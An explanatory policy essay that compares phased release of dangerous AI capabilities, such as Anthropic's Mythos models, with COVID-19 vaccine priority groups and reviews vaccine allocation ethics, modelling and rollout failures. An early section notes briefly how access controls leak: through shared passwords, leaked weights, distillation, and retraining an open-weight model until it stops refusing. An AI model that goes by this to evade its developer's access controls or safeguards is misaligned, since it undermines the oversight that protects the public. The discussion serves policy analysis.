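# Vaccine-style priority groups for the release of dangerous AI capabilities

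## What does it mean to release a dangerous AI capability in phases?

Phased release means giving something to chosen groups first and to everyone else later. Governments distributed the COVID-19 vaccines this way, and in 2026 AI companies began to do the same with some of their most capable models. On December 14, 2020, Sandra Lindsay, a critical care nurse in New York, became one of the first people in the United States to receive a vaccine outside a clinical trial, according to CBS News' *NY Nurse Sandra Lindsay Among First In US To Receive COVID Vaccination* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that most Americans would have to wait until the following spring at the earliest. In April 2026 the team that maintains the Firefox web browser similarly had early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 security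 flaws found with the model's help. Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

Covid-19 vaccines and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both went to selected groups first, but everyone else had to wait for different reasons. The vaccines were in short supply. The first American shipment was nearly 3 million doses for a country of about 330 million people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because of what an attacker might do with it. A priority order designed for a shortage may not work for a dangerous capability. The comparison is an inference from the similarity of the two cases, and it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

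### How a company controls who uses its model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer has adjusted through training until a computer running them gives useful answers. Developers usually keep this file to themselves and run the model on servers they control. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs communicate with the model, and receive only the answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

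Since every request passes through these servers, the company can decide who gets an account. It can also check applicants' identity, purpose and security beforehand, making them vetted users, and watch what they do afterwards. Shevlane described the rules for GPT-3, an earlier language model that OpenAI offered through its servers. The rules treated some uses as generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam), and left a middle group, such as writing social media posts, to case-by-case review. OpenAI could enforce them because it could see the traffic and block whoever broke them. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and began keeping all traffic on its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 30 days, so that it could spot attacks spread over many separate requests. It later suspended everyone's access to both models and then restored it, which a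 company cannot do when customers have the model on their own computers.

Access controls are slightly leaky. Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords with unapproved people. A model's weights may also leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. A determined user can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. These gaps don't make access controls useless, but any plan for an order of access has to assume that some people will get in early without permission.

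Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, because anyone can download its parameters and run them. Shevlane pointed out that the developer cannot take the file back if a danger comes to light later, and that one recipient can easily pass it to another. A user with the file can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reached the same conclusion about containment, and IISD, a sustainable-development institute, noted in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models.

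A dangerous capability can be released in phases only while it stays on servers that someone controls, and that may not be long. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds for a given dangerous skill, an order of access will matter for only some months, until open-weight models catch up.

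### Capabilities that serve both protection and attack

A capability is dual-use when it serves both protection and attack. The clearest example is finding software flaws. If a model reads a program's source code and reports a mistake that would let an outsider crash the machine, a maintainer can use the report to fix the mistake, but an attacker can use it to cause the crash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw of this kind in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a computer running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Once the maintainers had published a fix and users had installed it, knowing about the flaw was of very little use to an attacker.

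The order of access matters because it can give defenders, the people who protect systems or other people from attack, a head start. A head start is the time in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have, and it helps only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

Biology offers a less familiar example. Gene therapies often travel into the body inside the shell of a simple virus, and designers of such therapies want to know how a genetic change will affect the way the shell assembles. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on that problem, with unpublished candidates from a gene-therapy company, and its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models without any explicit training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Here the harm would not wait for a software update, and a defender has no equivalent of the patch that closes the hole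 for good, so a head start in biology may buy less than one in cybersecurity. (This last step is an inference; Anthropic draws no such comparison.)

In both examples, the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. A hospital's security tester and a thief may ask for the same thing. Shevlane made a related point about publishing technical know-how, arguing that there is no "sweet spot" at which a reader knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad. If the content of a request is not enough to decide whether to grant it, the decision has to depend partly on who is asking.

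How dangerous a particular model is remains an empirical question, and early users of Mythos Preview disagreed about it. Mozilla's team wrote that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model cannot. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool installed in billions of devices, was much less impressed in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan of his code reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after some hours of checking, his security team accepted only one, of low severity. He saw no evidence that the model was significantly better than earlier AI tools, though those tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes in curl, which left fewer easy flaws to find. His account also shows that formal priority does not guarantee direct access. He accepted an offer of access and signed a contract, but after weeks of waiting, someone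 else ran the scan and sent him the results.

### Three things called staged release

The phrase "staged release" covers at least three practices, which people easily run together.

One way to phase a release is by model size or date. The developer publishes a small, weak version, waits, and then publishes a larger one, or delays publication until it has studied the risks. In both cases, everyone gets access to the same version on the same day.

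A developer can also stage a release by function, offering the full model to everyone but with safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, that limit what users can get from it and are loosened over time. Claude Fable 5 works like this. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation attempts, and redirect them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. It planned to narrow them as they improved.

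The remaining practice is staging by user, in which only some people may use a capability now. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic chose both which functions to restrict and which users could have them. The result is an access tier, a level of permission that determines which model or functions a person may use and under what safeguards.

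Releasing a dangerous AI capability in phases resembles a vaccine programme only when the phases determine who gets access. Vaccine programmes sorted people into priority groups, sets of people with the same place in the order, and made more groups eligible in each phase. They did not start with a weaker dose and strengthen it later. In Britain, at least, people could not pay to be vaccinated sooner. *Who gets first dibs on a COVID-19 vaccine?* (Dunn, 2020) reported that no doses would be sold privately. Restricted release of an AI model, which means giving the model or its riskiest functions to selected users and not to the public, can follow the same pattern. Its last phase would be general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model.

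The vaccine comparison is imperfect because a vaccine queue ranks people in a single order, while AI access might need a separate list for each dangerous capability. Anthropic's plans for biology researchers, for example, involved removing the biology and chemistry safeguards while leaving the cyber ones in place, so a gene-therapy laboratory could get one capability early and still be waiting for another.

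### How the idea developed, 2019 to 2023

Phased release began with staging by model size. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but said it would publish only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model nine months after the first announcement. It wrote in its May update that the staging was meant to give people time to assess the models and judge the effects of each stage before the next. OpenAI's longer account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the same use of the time between releases.

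The GPT-2 release was also staged by user, to a small extent. While the public had the smaller versions, OpenAI shared the larger ones with partners in the AI and security communities. OpenAI reported that by August four research organisations were studying the unreleased full model. Researchers at Cornell University looked at how easily its text persuades people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. These partners were only measuring the danger, whereas the Firefox team, seven years later, would be making repairs before the public got access.

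The effect of the wait is hard to judge. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this may only show that GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. It also reported a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate it thought too low to rely on alone. Cornell's survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so the wait lasted partly because other organisations also chose not to publish.

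Shevlane's 2022 paper used the term "structured access" for arrangements in which the developer keeps the model and offers a controlled interaction with it. The developer limits who may use the system and for what, and sets up barriers that stop users from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example, because a smaller GPT-2 was worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded it could alter it. He mentioned in passing that a developer could offer "tiered access for different types of actors", but he did not work out which actors belonged in which tier.

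A year later Solaiman arranged the release options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Her gradient, based on systems from 2018 to 2022, measures how much of a system outsiders can access. She treated the choice of which outsiders get access as a separate one, called gating, and a developer can gate a hosted model or, less reliably, a downloadable one. Across the gradient she saw a tension between openness, which spreads power and lets more people examine a system, and closure, which makes misuse easier to control but leaves the critical decisions with a few large companies.

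Companies have since begun restricting whole models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to roughly 40 more organisations, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). The intended users included the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software, the freely shared code that hospitals, banks and telephone networks run on. Zemlin (2026), head of the Linux Foundation, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that these maintainers should get the model free of charge, because the best security tools had until then gone to organisations with large budgets.

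That is already an argument about priority, and it leads to the two main questions of this subject. Can the reasoning behind vaccine phases produce an order of access to a dangerous AI capability that both its users and the people left waiting have good reason to accept? And should the company that built the model, a government, or somebody else set that order?

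## How did vaccine programmes decide who went first?

In the second half of 2020, expert committees in the United States and Britain set out who should get the first doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and why. They broadly agreed that the aim was to prevent deaths and keep hospitals working, but they ranked groups differently because they disagreed about how much a person's job should count and how finely a mass programme could sort people.

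### Four kinds of risk

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, asked a committee to draft a general framework. In the National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), the committee gave people higher priority the more likely they were to:

- catch the virus
- become severely ill or die if they caught it
- leave other people without something they depended on, if they fell ill
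- pass the virus on

Nobody had the data to score every individual, so the committee rated a typical member of each group as high, medium or low on each risk, relative to the general population. The ratings were the committee's own expert judgement. These are nine of its thirteen groups:

| Group | Catching it | Severe illness or death | Harm to society | Passing it on | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
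| High-risk health workers | High | Medium | High | High | 1a |
| People with two or more serious conditions | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | 1b |
| Older adults in shared or crowded housing | High | High | Low | Medium | 1b |
| Teachers, school and childcare staff | High | Medium | High | High | 2 |
| People in homeless shelters or group homes, and staff | High | High | Low | High | 2 |
| People with moderate conditions | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 2 |
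| All other older adults | Medium | High | Low | Low | 2 |
| Young adults | High | Low | Medium | High | 3 |
| Workers in other important industries | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 3 |

The ratings alone did not determine the phases. Teachers got the same ratings as health workers but were placed one phase later. People with moderate conditions and workers in other important industries were both rated "medium" on all four risks, but were placed in different phases. The committee deliberately set no weights for the risks because they combine in different ways. For example, someone who is often exposed to the virus but rarely meets other people may do little to spread it.

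Teachers waited longer than nurses because, in the early phases, the committee put preventing deaths and keeping health and emergency services going ahead of slowing the spread. It reasoned that death is irreversible, while society can at least partly reverse the effects of an online semester. It was also planning for a first supply that would cover only 3 to 5% of Americans, too few to slow an epidemic, and the vaccine trials would not show whether vaccinated people could still infect others. The committee thought that slowing transmission might reasonably come first in a country that already had the virus under control, as New Zealand did.

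The committee also had to decide whether to count deaths or years of life lost. Counting years could favour the young, because a young adult who dies loses more years than a 70-year-old. The committee counted deaths, partly because people aged 65 to 74 were about 90 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as people aged 18 to 29. A young adult has perhaps four times as many years left to lose (a rough estimate, not the committee's), which is far smaller than the ninetyfold difference in risk, so the two measures would have given much the same order. The choice would have mattered more in a pandemic like that of 1918, which killed many young adults.

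Phase 1a would cover about 5% of the population, and phase 1 as a whole about 15%. Phase 2 would add 30 to 35%, and everyone else would become eligible in phases 3 and 4. Groups within a phase had equal priority. The committee accepted a lottery within a group if there were too few doses for everyone in it and its members did not differ further in risk.

### The American order

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive vaccines. It recommended the first phase on December 1, 2020 and the next two on December 20. Dooling, Marin and colleagues (2021), in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation*, give the size of each phase, counting nobody twice:

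| Phase | Who could get the vaccine | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Health care personnel; residents of long-term care facilities | 24 million |
| 1b | Frontline essential workers; people aged 75 and over | 49 million |
| 1c | People aged 65 to 74; people aged 16 to 64 with high-risk conditions; other essential workers | 129 million |
| 2 | Everyone else aged 16 and over | The remainder |

Frontline workers were those who had to work on site and within six feet of the public or their colleagues. ACIP included police officers, firefighters, teachers, farm and factory workers, and grocery and postal staff in this group. It left other essential workers, such as bank tellers and people in energy or telecommunications, until phase 1c.

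Phase 1b included two groups for different reasons. People aged 75 and over were included mainly because of their high death rate: 719 of every 100,000 had died by December 20. Frontline workers were included because their jobs exposed them to the virus and other people relied on their work. Dooling and colleagues described the result as a balance between preventing illness and death and limiting disruption to society. This put a healthy 30-year-old grocery worker ahead of a 70-year-old, even though 188 of every 100,000 people aged 65 to 74 had already died.

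The first three phases together covered about 202 million people, roughly three in five Americans. A priority list that broad does little to rank the people in its later phases, and ACIP expected states to sort people further within a phase if they had to.

ACIP agreed on its ethical principles before it decided the order of priority. McClung, Chamberland and colleagues (2020), in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies*, list four principles: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, mitigate health inequities, and promote transparency. Few people would object to these, but they are hard to turn into a ranking. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, an essay by critics who accepted ACIP's principles on benefit, justice and inequity, argues that some of its recommendations contradicted them. *Queue questions*,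 an article on the ethics of vaccine priority, makes a similar complaint about the World Health Organization's six principles, which it calls "underspecified". Well-being, for example, leads to different priorities depending on whose well-being counts and over how long.

### The British order

Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) relied on age far more heavily. JCVI's *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020) set out nine groups:

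1. Residents of care homes for older adults, and their carers
2. People aged 80 and over, and frontline health and social care workers
3. People aged 75 and over
4. People aged 70 and over, and clinically extremely vulnerable people
5. People aged 65 and over
6. People aged 16 to 64 with underlying conditions that raise their risk
7. People aged 60 and over
8. People aged 55 and over
9. People aged 50 and over

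JCVI matched this order to an estimate of how many people in each group would need a vaccine to prevent one death. The number is 1 divided by the product of two things, a person's risk of dying without the vaccine and the share of such deaths the vaccine prevents. ACIP's death rates give a rough idea of how it behaves. If those rates had repeated themselves, a vaccine that prevented 90% of deaths would have saved one life for about every 155 people vaccinated at 75 and over, and one for about every 590 aged 65 to 74. (This is an illustration with American figures. JCVI used British data from March to June 2020.)

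JCVI used the same measure to place people whose risk did not come from age. Younger adults who were clinically extremely vulnerable had about the same risk of death as people aged 70 to 74, so they joined group 4. JCVI estimated that the nine groups together accounted for around 99% of preventable deaths, including deaths among people who had caught the virus at work. It therefore saw no need to rank other occupations in the first phase.

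Pressure to rank by occupation was stronger in the second phase, when only adults under 50 remained. JCVI (2021) again refused, and advised vaccinating people in their forties, then their thirties, then those aged 18 to 29. It accepted that some jobs carried a higher risk, but it had no reliable figures on exposure for every occupation, and doctors' records did not routinely include a patient's job. Ranking by job could also discriminate against people whose occupations were missing from the data. New arrangements for reaching particular workforces would slow the programme, and modelling had suggested that speed mattered most. The workers most often harmed were men in their forties, who would come first under an age rule anyway.

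JCVI's argument for a simple rule is strong when everyone's wait is short. Britain had vaccinated more than 18 million people in under twelve weeks, so a 35-year-old bus driver given lower priority under the age rule would not have to wait much longer. The argument also depended on age being a good indicator of risk and already being in everyone's medical records. The case for a simple rule is weaker where the wait is long or no such indicator exists.

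### Why health workers came early

McClung and colleagues found "a clear consensus" across published frameworks that the first doses should go to health personnel. Their death toll mostly does not explain this priority. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Interim Recommendation for Allocating Initial Supplies* (Dooling, McClung and colleagues, 2020) lists 858 reported deaths among the country's 21 million health personnel, or about 4 per 100,000. About 70,000 residents of skilled nursing facilities, a far smaller group, had died. With the same 90% vaccine, about 27,000 health workers would need to be vaccinated to prevent one death among them. The reported count was certainly too low, but even with ten times as many deaths, health workers would rank far below people in their late sixties on this number-needed measure.

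Vaccine committees had four reasons to put health workers first. A nurse on a COVID ward, for example, was exposed to the virus every day, was hard to replace, could infect frail patients and had already taken risks for others. Because all four reasons applied to the same people, the committees didn't have to decide which mattered most. Anyone who applies the idea to another setting has to rank the reasons, because each one taken alone selects different people.

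**Exposure.** The National Academies cited a study of American and British data in which frontline health workers had nearly 12 times the general population's risk of testing positive. Twenty-three states also reported 16,233 cases in outbreaks at meat and poultry plants in April and May 2020, according to Dooling and colleagues. The National Academies' committee rated young adults, prisoners and homeless people as highly likely to catch the virus, so exposure alone would have put them near the front. The committee told planners to judge workers by their actual exposure, not their job title, which brought in hospital cleaners and funeral workers and left out police officers who faced no extra risk.

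**Value to the response.** McClung and colleagues described a "multiplier effect", in which workers who stay healthy protect other people's health or keep society running. By this criterion alone, an engineer at a waterworks might come before a hospital receptionist. The National Academies' committee said that no person is more valuable than another, although some jobs were more valuable in the emergency. It also avoided the label "essential worker", because some people in vital industries could work from home. A worker in a valuable job who is unlikely to fall ill gains little from an early dose, so this criterion works best when combined with exposure.

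One reason to vaccinate some workers early was to protect the people they cared for. This applied most strongly to care-home staff and home carers, many of whom worked in more than one place. It did not apply to laboratory technicians who never saw patients, however useful their work. It also depended on the vaccine stopping people from passing the virus on, which nobody had shown in December 2020. JCVI counted a possible reduction in transmission as an added benefit of vaccinating health workers, but it would not vaccinate the families of people with weak immune systems on that ground alone until it had evidence.

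**Reciprocity** is the idea that society owes something to people who took risks on its behalf. The World Health Organization included it among its principles, but ACIP did not. The National Academies rejected it as a criterion, calling it too broad and vague to identify who qualifies, and pointed out that society can honour people in other ways. Yet their committee's case for first responders mentions "reciprocity for the assumption of additional risk". The inconsistency is understandable, because unlike reciprocity, which rewards past risks, the other reasons for priority depend on the future benefits of a dose. A nurse who worked through the first wave, caught the virus and then retired has a strong claim to gratitude but may gain very little from an early dose.

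In software security too, the two reasons would support putting different groups first: exposure would support the organisations that criminals attack most often, while protection of others would support the maintainers of code that many organisations use, whether or not anyone attacks the maintainers themselves. This is an inference, and no vaccine committee considered it.

### Direct and indirect protection

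A vaccine programme can protect frail people directly by vaccinating them or, if the vaccine reduces transmission, indirectly by vaccinating the people who might infect them. These two approaches competed for scarce COVID-19 doses because the people most likely to die were old, while the people who spread the virus most were younger adults with many contacts.

Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches by simulation in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*. Their model moves people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. It includes estimates of how often each age group meets every other, how easily each group catches the virus, and how likely an infected person of each age is to die. They ran it for a simulated year under five policies, giving the first doses to people under 20, to those aged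 20 to 49, to all adults, to people over 60, or to everyone. They assumed that at most 70% of any age group would accept a dose. In the main runs, the vaccine was 90% effective and also blocked transmission, and 0.2% of the population received it each day.

The main runs differed in how fast the virus spread. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Bubar and colleagues used 1.5 for substantial spread and 1.15 for an epidemic held down by strict precautions.

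With an R₀ of 1.5, vaccinating the over-60s first led to the fewest deaths at every level of supply tested, up to doses for half the population. Vaccinating people aged 20 to 49 first led to the fewest infections at both speeds. The results for an R₀ of 1.5 held across the countries studied, with few exceptions.

Three sets of conditions reversed the result for deaths, so that vaccinating younger adults first saved more lives:

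- The virus was spreading slowly (R₀ of 1.15) and the vaccine blocked at least 80% of transmission.
- The virus was spreading slowly, and either the rollout was no faster than 0.2% of people a day or there were doses for no more than a quarter of the population.
- The vaccine worked very well in younger adults and very badly in older ones.

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why slow spread matters. If everyone mixes evenly, an epidemic stops growing once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. That is about 13% for an R₀ of 1.15 and 33% for 1.5. At 0.2% of people a day and 90% effectiveness, vaccination alone would take about ten weeks to reach the first figure and six months to reach the second. Indirect protection can therefore arrive in time when the virus is spreading slowly. When it is spreading fast, many older people will catch it before the younger people around them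 are immune. (The model itself is more detailed, since age groups do not mix evenly.)

Bubar and colleagues concluded that vaccinating older people first was the best or nearly the best way to prevent deaths under almost any plausible conditions. In the cases where vaccinating younger adults first saved more lives, the advantage was small. Even a vaccine whose effectiveness fell from 90% at age 60 to 50% at age 80 saved the most lives when the over-60s got it first, as long as R₀ was 1.5.

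In *Science Advances*, Laura Matrajt, Elizabeth Brown and their colleagues used a computer to search for the best division of doses among age groups, rather than comparing a few fixed policies. They did this for 100 combinations of vaccine effectiveness and supply. Fred Hutch's *Who should we vaccinate first?* (2021) explains that they assumed an end to social distancing and at least a year of immunity after infection or vaccination. With a weak vaccine and few doses, the best way to prevent deaths was to vaccinate people aged 75 and over first. With a vaccine more than 60% effective and enough of it for half the population, it was better, even for preventing deaths, to start with the younger groups who spread the virus most.

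Much of the apparent conflict with Bubar's result comes from timing. The main analysis by Matrajt's team assumed that all doses had been given before the simulated epidemic began, so indirect protection was in place from the first day. Bubar's team modelled gradual vaccination while the virus spread. Fred Hutch reports that when Matrajt's team also modelled vaccination over two years, slower campaigns favoured older people and faster ones gave more weight to the main transmitters. Hogan, Winskill and Watson (2020), in *Modelling the allocation and impact of a COVID-19 vaccine*, found a similar switch. They put older and high-risk people first when there were doses for less than 20% of a country's population, and the main transmitters first when there were more.

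The best order depended on the programme's aim as well as the vaccine supply. Matrajt's team found that doses should go to younger people to prevent symptomatic infections or ordinary hospital admissions, but to older people to prevent deaths or admissions to intensive care. The two allocations differed most when there was vaccine for less than 30% of the population, which is when a priority order matters most. *Vaccination strategies for different contact patterns*, a later modelling study, describes the same trade-off, in which vaccinating the oldest first means fewer deaths but more infections. Modelling can show how large the trade-off is, but people still have to decide which outcome to prioritise.

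The models also left out much of what the committees debated. *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* notes that most such studies looked only at age, and that none combined all the characteristics ACIP used. Bubar's and Matrajt's teams both assumed that frontline health workers would get the first doses, and modelled only how to allocate the doses after that. Their results support putting older people ahead of younger ones in a fast-moving epidemic, but they provide no evidence for putting health workers ahead of both.

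## What happened when the vaccine phases were carried out?

Every American state had started vaccinating by December 16, 2020, according to *Phased Implementation of COVID-19 Vaccination*, but the federal priority order was only advice, and each state wrote its own list. *A Rapid Review of COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization in the U.S* (Jain, Schwarz and Lorgelly, 2021) compared those lists with the federal one. States mostly followed the federal order for health workers and care homes, which came first, and varied more on other groups and on age thresholds.

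In prisons, the priority lists did not match the risks they were meant to reflect. Prisoners and prison staff share the same buildings, and the National Academies had rated prisoners as highly likely to catch the virus. Yet 49% of the plans that states and Washington, D.C. had drawn up by the end of December put prison staff in phase 1, and only 22% put prisoners there, according to *COVID-19 vaccine prioritization of incarcerated people relative to other vulnerable groups*. Nearly half did not say when prisoners would get the vaccine. Staff can carry the virus in from outside, which is a good reason to vaccinate them early but does not explain why so many plans gave no timing for prisoners.

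### Offers and uptake in care homes

Care home residents and staff had about the strongest claim to early vaccination of any group. By March 2021 about 182,000 of them had died of COVID-19, almost a third of all American deaths from the disease (Lee, Althomsons and colleagues, *Disparities in COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage Among Health Care Personnel*, 2021). The federal government therefore arranged for pharmacy companies to hold vaccination clinics inside the homes.

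*Early COVID-19 First-Dose Vaccination Coverage Among Residents and Staff Members* (Gharpure, Guo and colleagues, 2021) covers the first month of this programme in 11,460 skilled nursing facilities, which are homes that provide medical care. In the median facility, 77.8% of residents had a first dose by January 17, but only 37.5% of staff did. The median for staff ranged from 19.4% to 67.4% across states.

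Many staff did not want the vaccine yet. Shortage does not explain the low figure for them, because the pharmacies had enough vaccine for everyone in each home and brought it to the workplace. In a November 2020 survey that Gharpure and colleagues cite, 45% of care-home workers said they would take a vaccine as soon as they could get one, and another 24% said they might later. Their most common worry was side effects.

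The true figure for staff was probably somewhat higher. The count left out workers who were vaccinated at a hospital or a health department clinic, and some homes may have spread staff over several clinics so that they would not all feel ill on the same day. The staff headcounts came from payrolls for the previous July to September, which would include people who had since left. Resident headcounts were rough too, and in almost one facility in five the number of vaccinated residents exceeded the headcount. Better counting would narrow the gap between staff and residents but, given workers' survey answers, probably would not close it.

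The gap matters because one of the main reasons for putting care-home staff first was to protect residents. Most residents got direct protection in the first month, but they got much less of the indirect protection that the plan relied on.

Britain had a milder version of the same problem. Heather Hallett, who chairs the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, says in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that most people accepted the vaccine when their turn came, but uptake was lower in poorer areas and in some ethnic minority communities. She attributes this to worries about safety and a lack of trust in authority, which giving people earlier access does not repair.

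### Stanford's formula

Hospitals had to rank their own staff because the first deliveries did not cover everyone in phase 1a. Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses for its first round in December 2020. It picked only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (Michigan Public, 2020). Residents are doctors still in training after medical school, and many of Stanford's were treating COVID-19 patients. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients got places ahead of them.

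Stanford blamed an algorithm. PBS (2020) described it as a rules-based formula, so people had chosen every input and weight. Each employee got a score between 0 and 3.48, based on age, job and state guidelines, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Government Technology reported that employees earned points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger, and for working in a job and department where COVID-19 was common.

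Residents scored badly for both age and location. Most are over 25 and decades younger than 65, so few could earn points for age. Residents told Palo Alto Online (2020) that they had no assigned "location" because they rotate between units, so they scored zero for it. A resident who worked on a different COVID ward each month therefore got no more points for location than someone who worked on none.

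The mistake was also easy to miss when looking at a larger batch of doses. Mary Leonard, the chair of paediatrics, wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows (doctors in further specialist training) within the first 10,000 doses. Stanford's leaders had not realised that almost none of them would fall within the first 5,000. According to a letter from the chief residents, the leaders learned of the error on a Tuesday and did not fix it before vaccination began that Friday. Niraj Sehgal, the hospital's chief medical officer, would not say whether the leaders had known. He said the lists were drafts for review and people had taken them as final.

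More than 200 residents and fellows protested on December 18. Stanford apologised and replaced the formula with a cruder method, asking department heads to name the people at highest risk. The new plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency departments, intensive care and COVID units at the top. It still took some account of age and health. Department and education leaders decided that faculty members who already had a place in the queue would wait until all front-line trainees had been vaccinated. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received their first dose.

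Sehgal pointed out that any set of weights favours somebody. More weight on the risk of severe illness moves younger workers down the list, and more weight on caring for COVID-19 patients moves other people down. This is a fair defence of the points for age, but not of the zeros for location, which came from a gap in the records and not from a judgement about who deserved a dose.

The error cost the residents only a few days. But they were unusually well placed to correct it, since they had a council to speak for them, could see who was on the list and knew how to reach reporters. If the formula had passed over a group of contract cleaners in the same way, the mistake might have lasted much longer. (That is an inference from how the correction came about.)

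### States that opened faster than their supply

States had fewer problems while they were vaccinating health workers and care-home residents, because officials knew who these people were and where to find them. People over 65 were harder to find because they were spread across each state. By late January 2021, more than half the states had opened vaccination to older adults, some from age 75 and others from 65, according to *How rapid COVID vaccine rollouts ‘backfired’ in some U.S. states* (Johnson and Forster, 2021). Both the outgoing Trump administration and the incoming Biden team had urged states to open vaccination to this group.

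Governors departed from the federal priority order for different reasons. Florida's governor boasted of ignoring federal advice when he opened vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over in December, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021). Others wanted to vaccinate particular workers sooner, such as those on farms or in food factories, which was a sensible use of local knowledge.

Making more people eligible did not bring a state more vaccine. *The role of hesitancy and infrastructure in the equity and efficiency* compares five states. Mississippi had made about 60% of its people eligible by mid-January, while the other four, including California and Ohio, did not make most of their people eligible until at least April. Cumulative deliveries still rose similarly in all five states, which suggests that the federal government distributed doses in proportion to population.

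In South Carolina, a 71-year-old man booked an appointment as soon as his age group became eligible on January 13. The next day, the hospital cancelled his appointment and thousands of others because it was short of vaccine. In Missouri, a paediatrician drove about 30 people to vaccination events, often in out-of-the-way places, because the cities had run out. All these people formally had priority, but having a car and a free day could matter more in practice.

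The Associated Press and Surgo Ventures, a nonprofit health-data organisation, compared the states as of March 10, 2021. States that had opened to more people had often vaccinated fewer. Seven of the ten slowest states had made a larger than average share of residents eligible, and five of the ten fastest had kept their rules tight. These are four of the states, with the figures for West Virginia from WKBW, a television station:

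| State | Share of adults eligible | Doses given per 100,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 26% | 42,614 |
| Missouri | 61% | 35,341 |
| West Virginia | 72% | 42,620 |
| Mississippi | 83% | 35,174 |

West Virginia and California do not fit the pattern of stricter states vaccinating faster. West Virginia opened widely and still vaccinated quickly, but it had started slowly and built up its clinics first. California had some of the strictest rules in the country but gave fewer than 37,000 doses per 100,000 adults. The comparison also left out Alaska, which was vaccinating quickly and had opened to everyone aged 16 and over the day before the cut-off.

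The figures show that a state could keep its rules tight and still be among the fastest, which many people at the time doubted. They cannot show that wide eligibility slowed a state down, because the cause may partly run the other way. A state where few people come forward has good reason to invite more. Mississippi may be an example. KFF Health News' *In America, Covid Vaccine Eligibility Is a ‘Crazy Quilt’ of State Rules* reported that it had more than 30,000 unfilled appointments days after it opened to all adults.

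### Simple rules and detailed ones

Britain's JCVI refused to rank people by occupation, partly because it expected this to slow the programme. American states used many more categories, and their experience gives some evidence on whether the JCVI was right.

Detailed rules were harder for people to understand. Schurr, Luisi and colleagues surveyed 898 unvaccinated people in six states in March and April 2021 for *Association of Guideline Complexity With Individuals’ Ability to Determine Eligibility* (2022). They asked people whether they were eligible, then checked the answers against their state's rules. In Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the rules were shorter, 78% of eligible people knew they were eligible, compared with 61% in California, New York and Pennsylvania, which each had more than 30 criteria.

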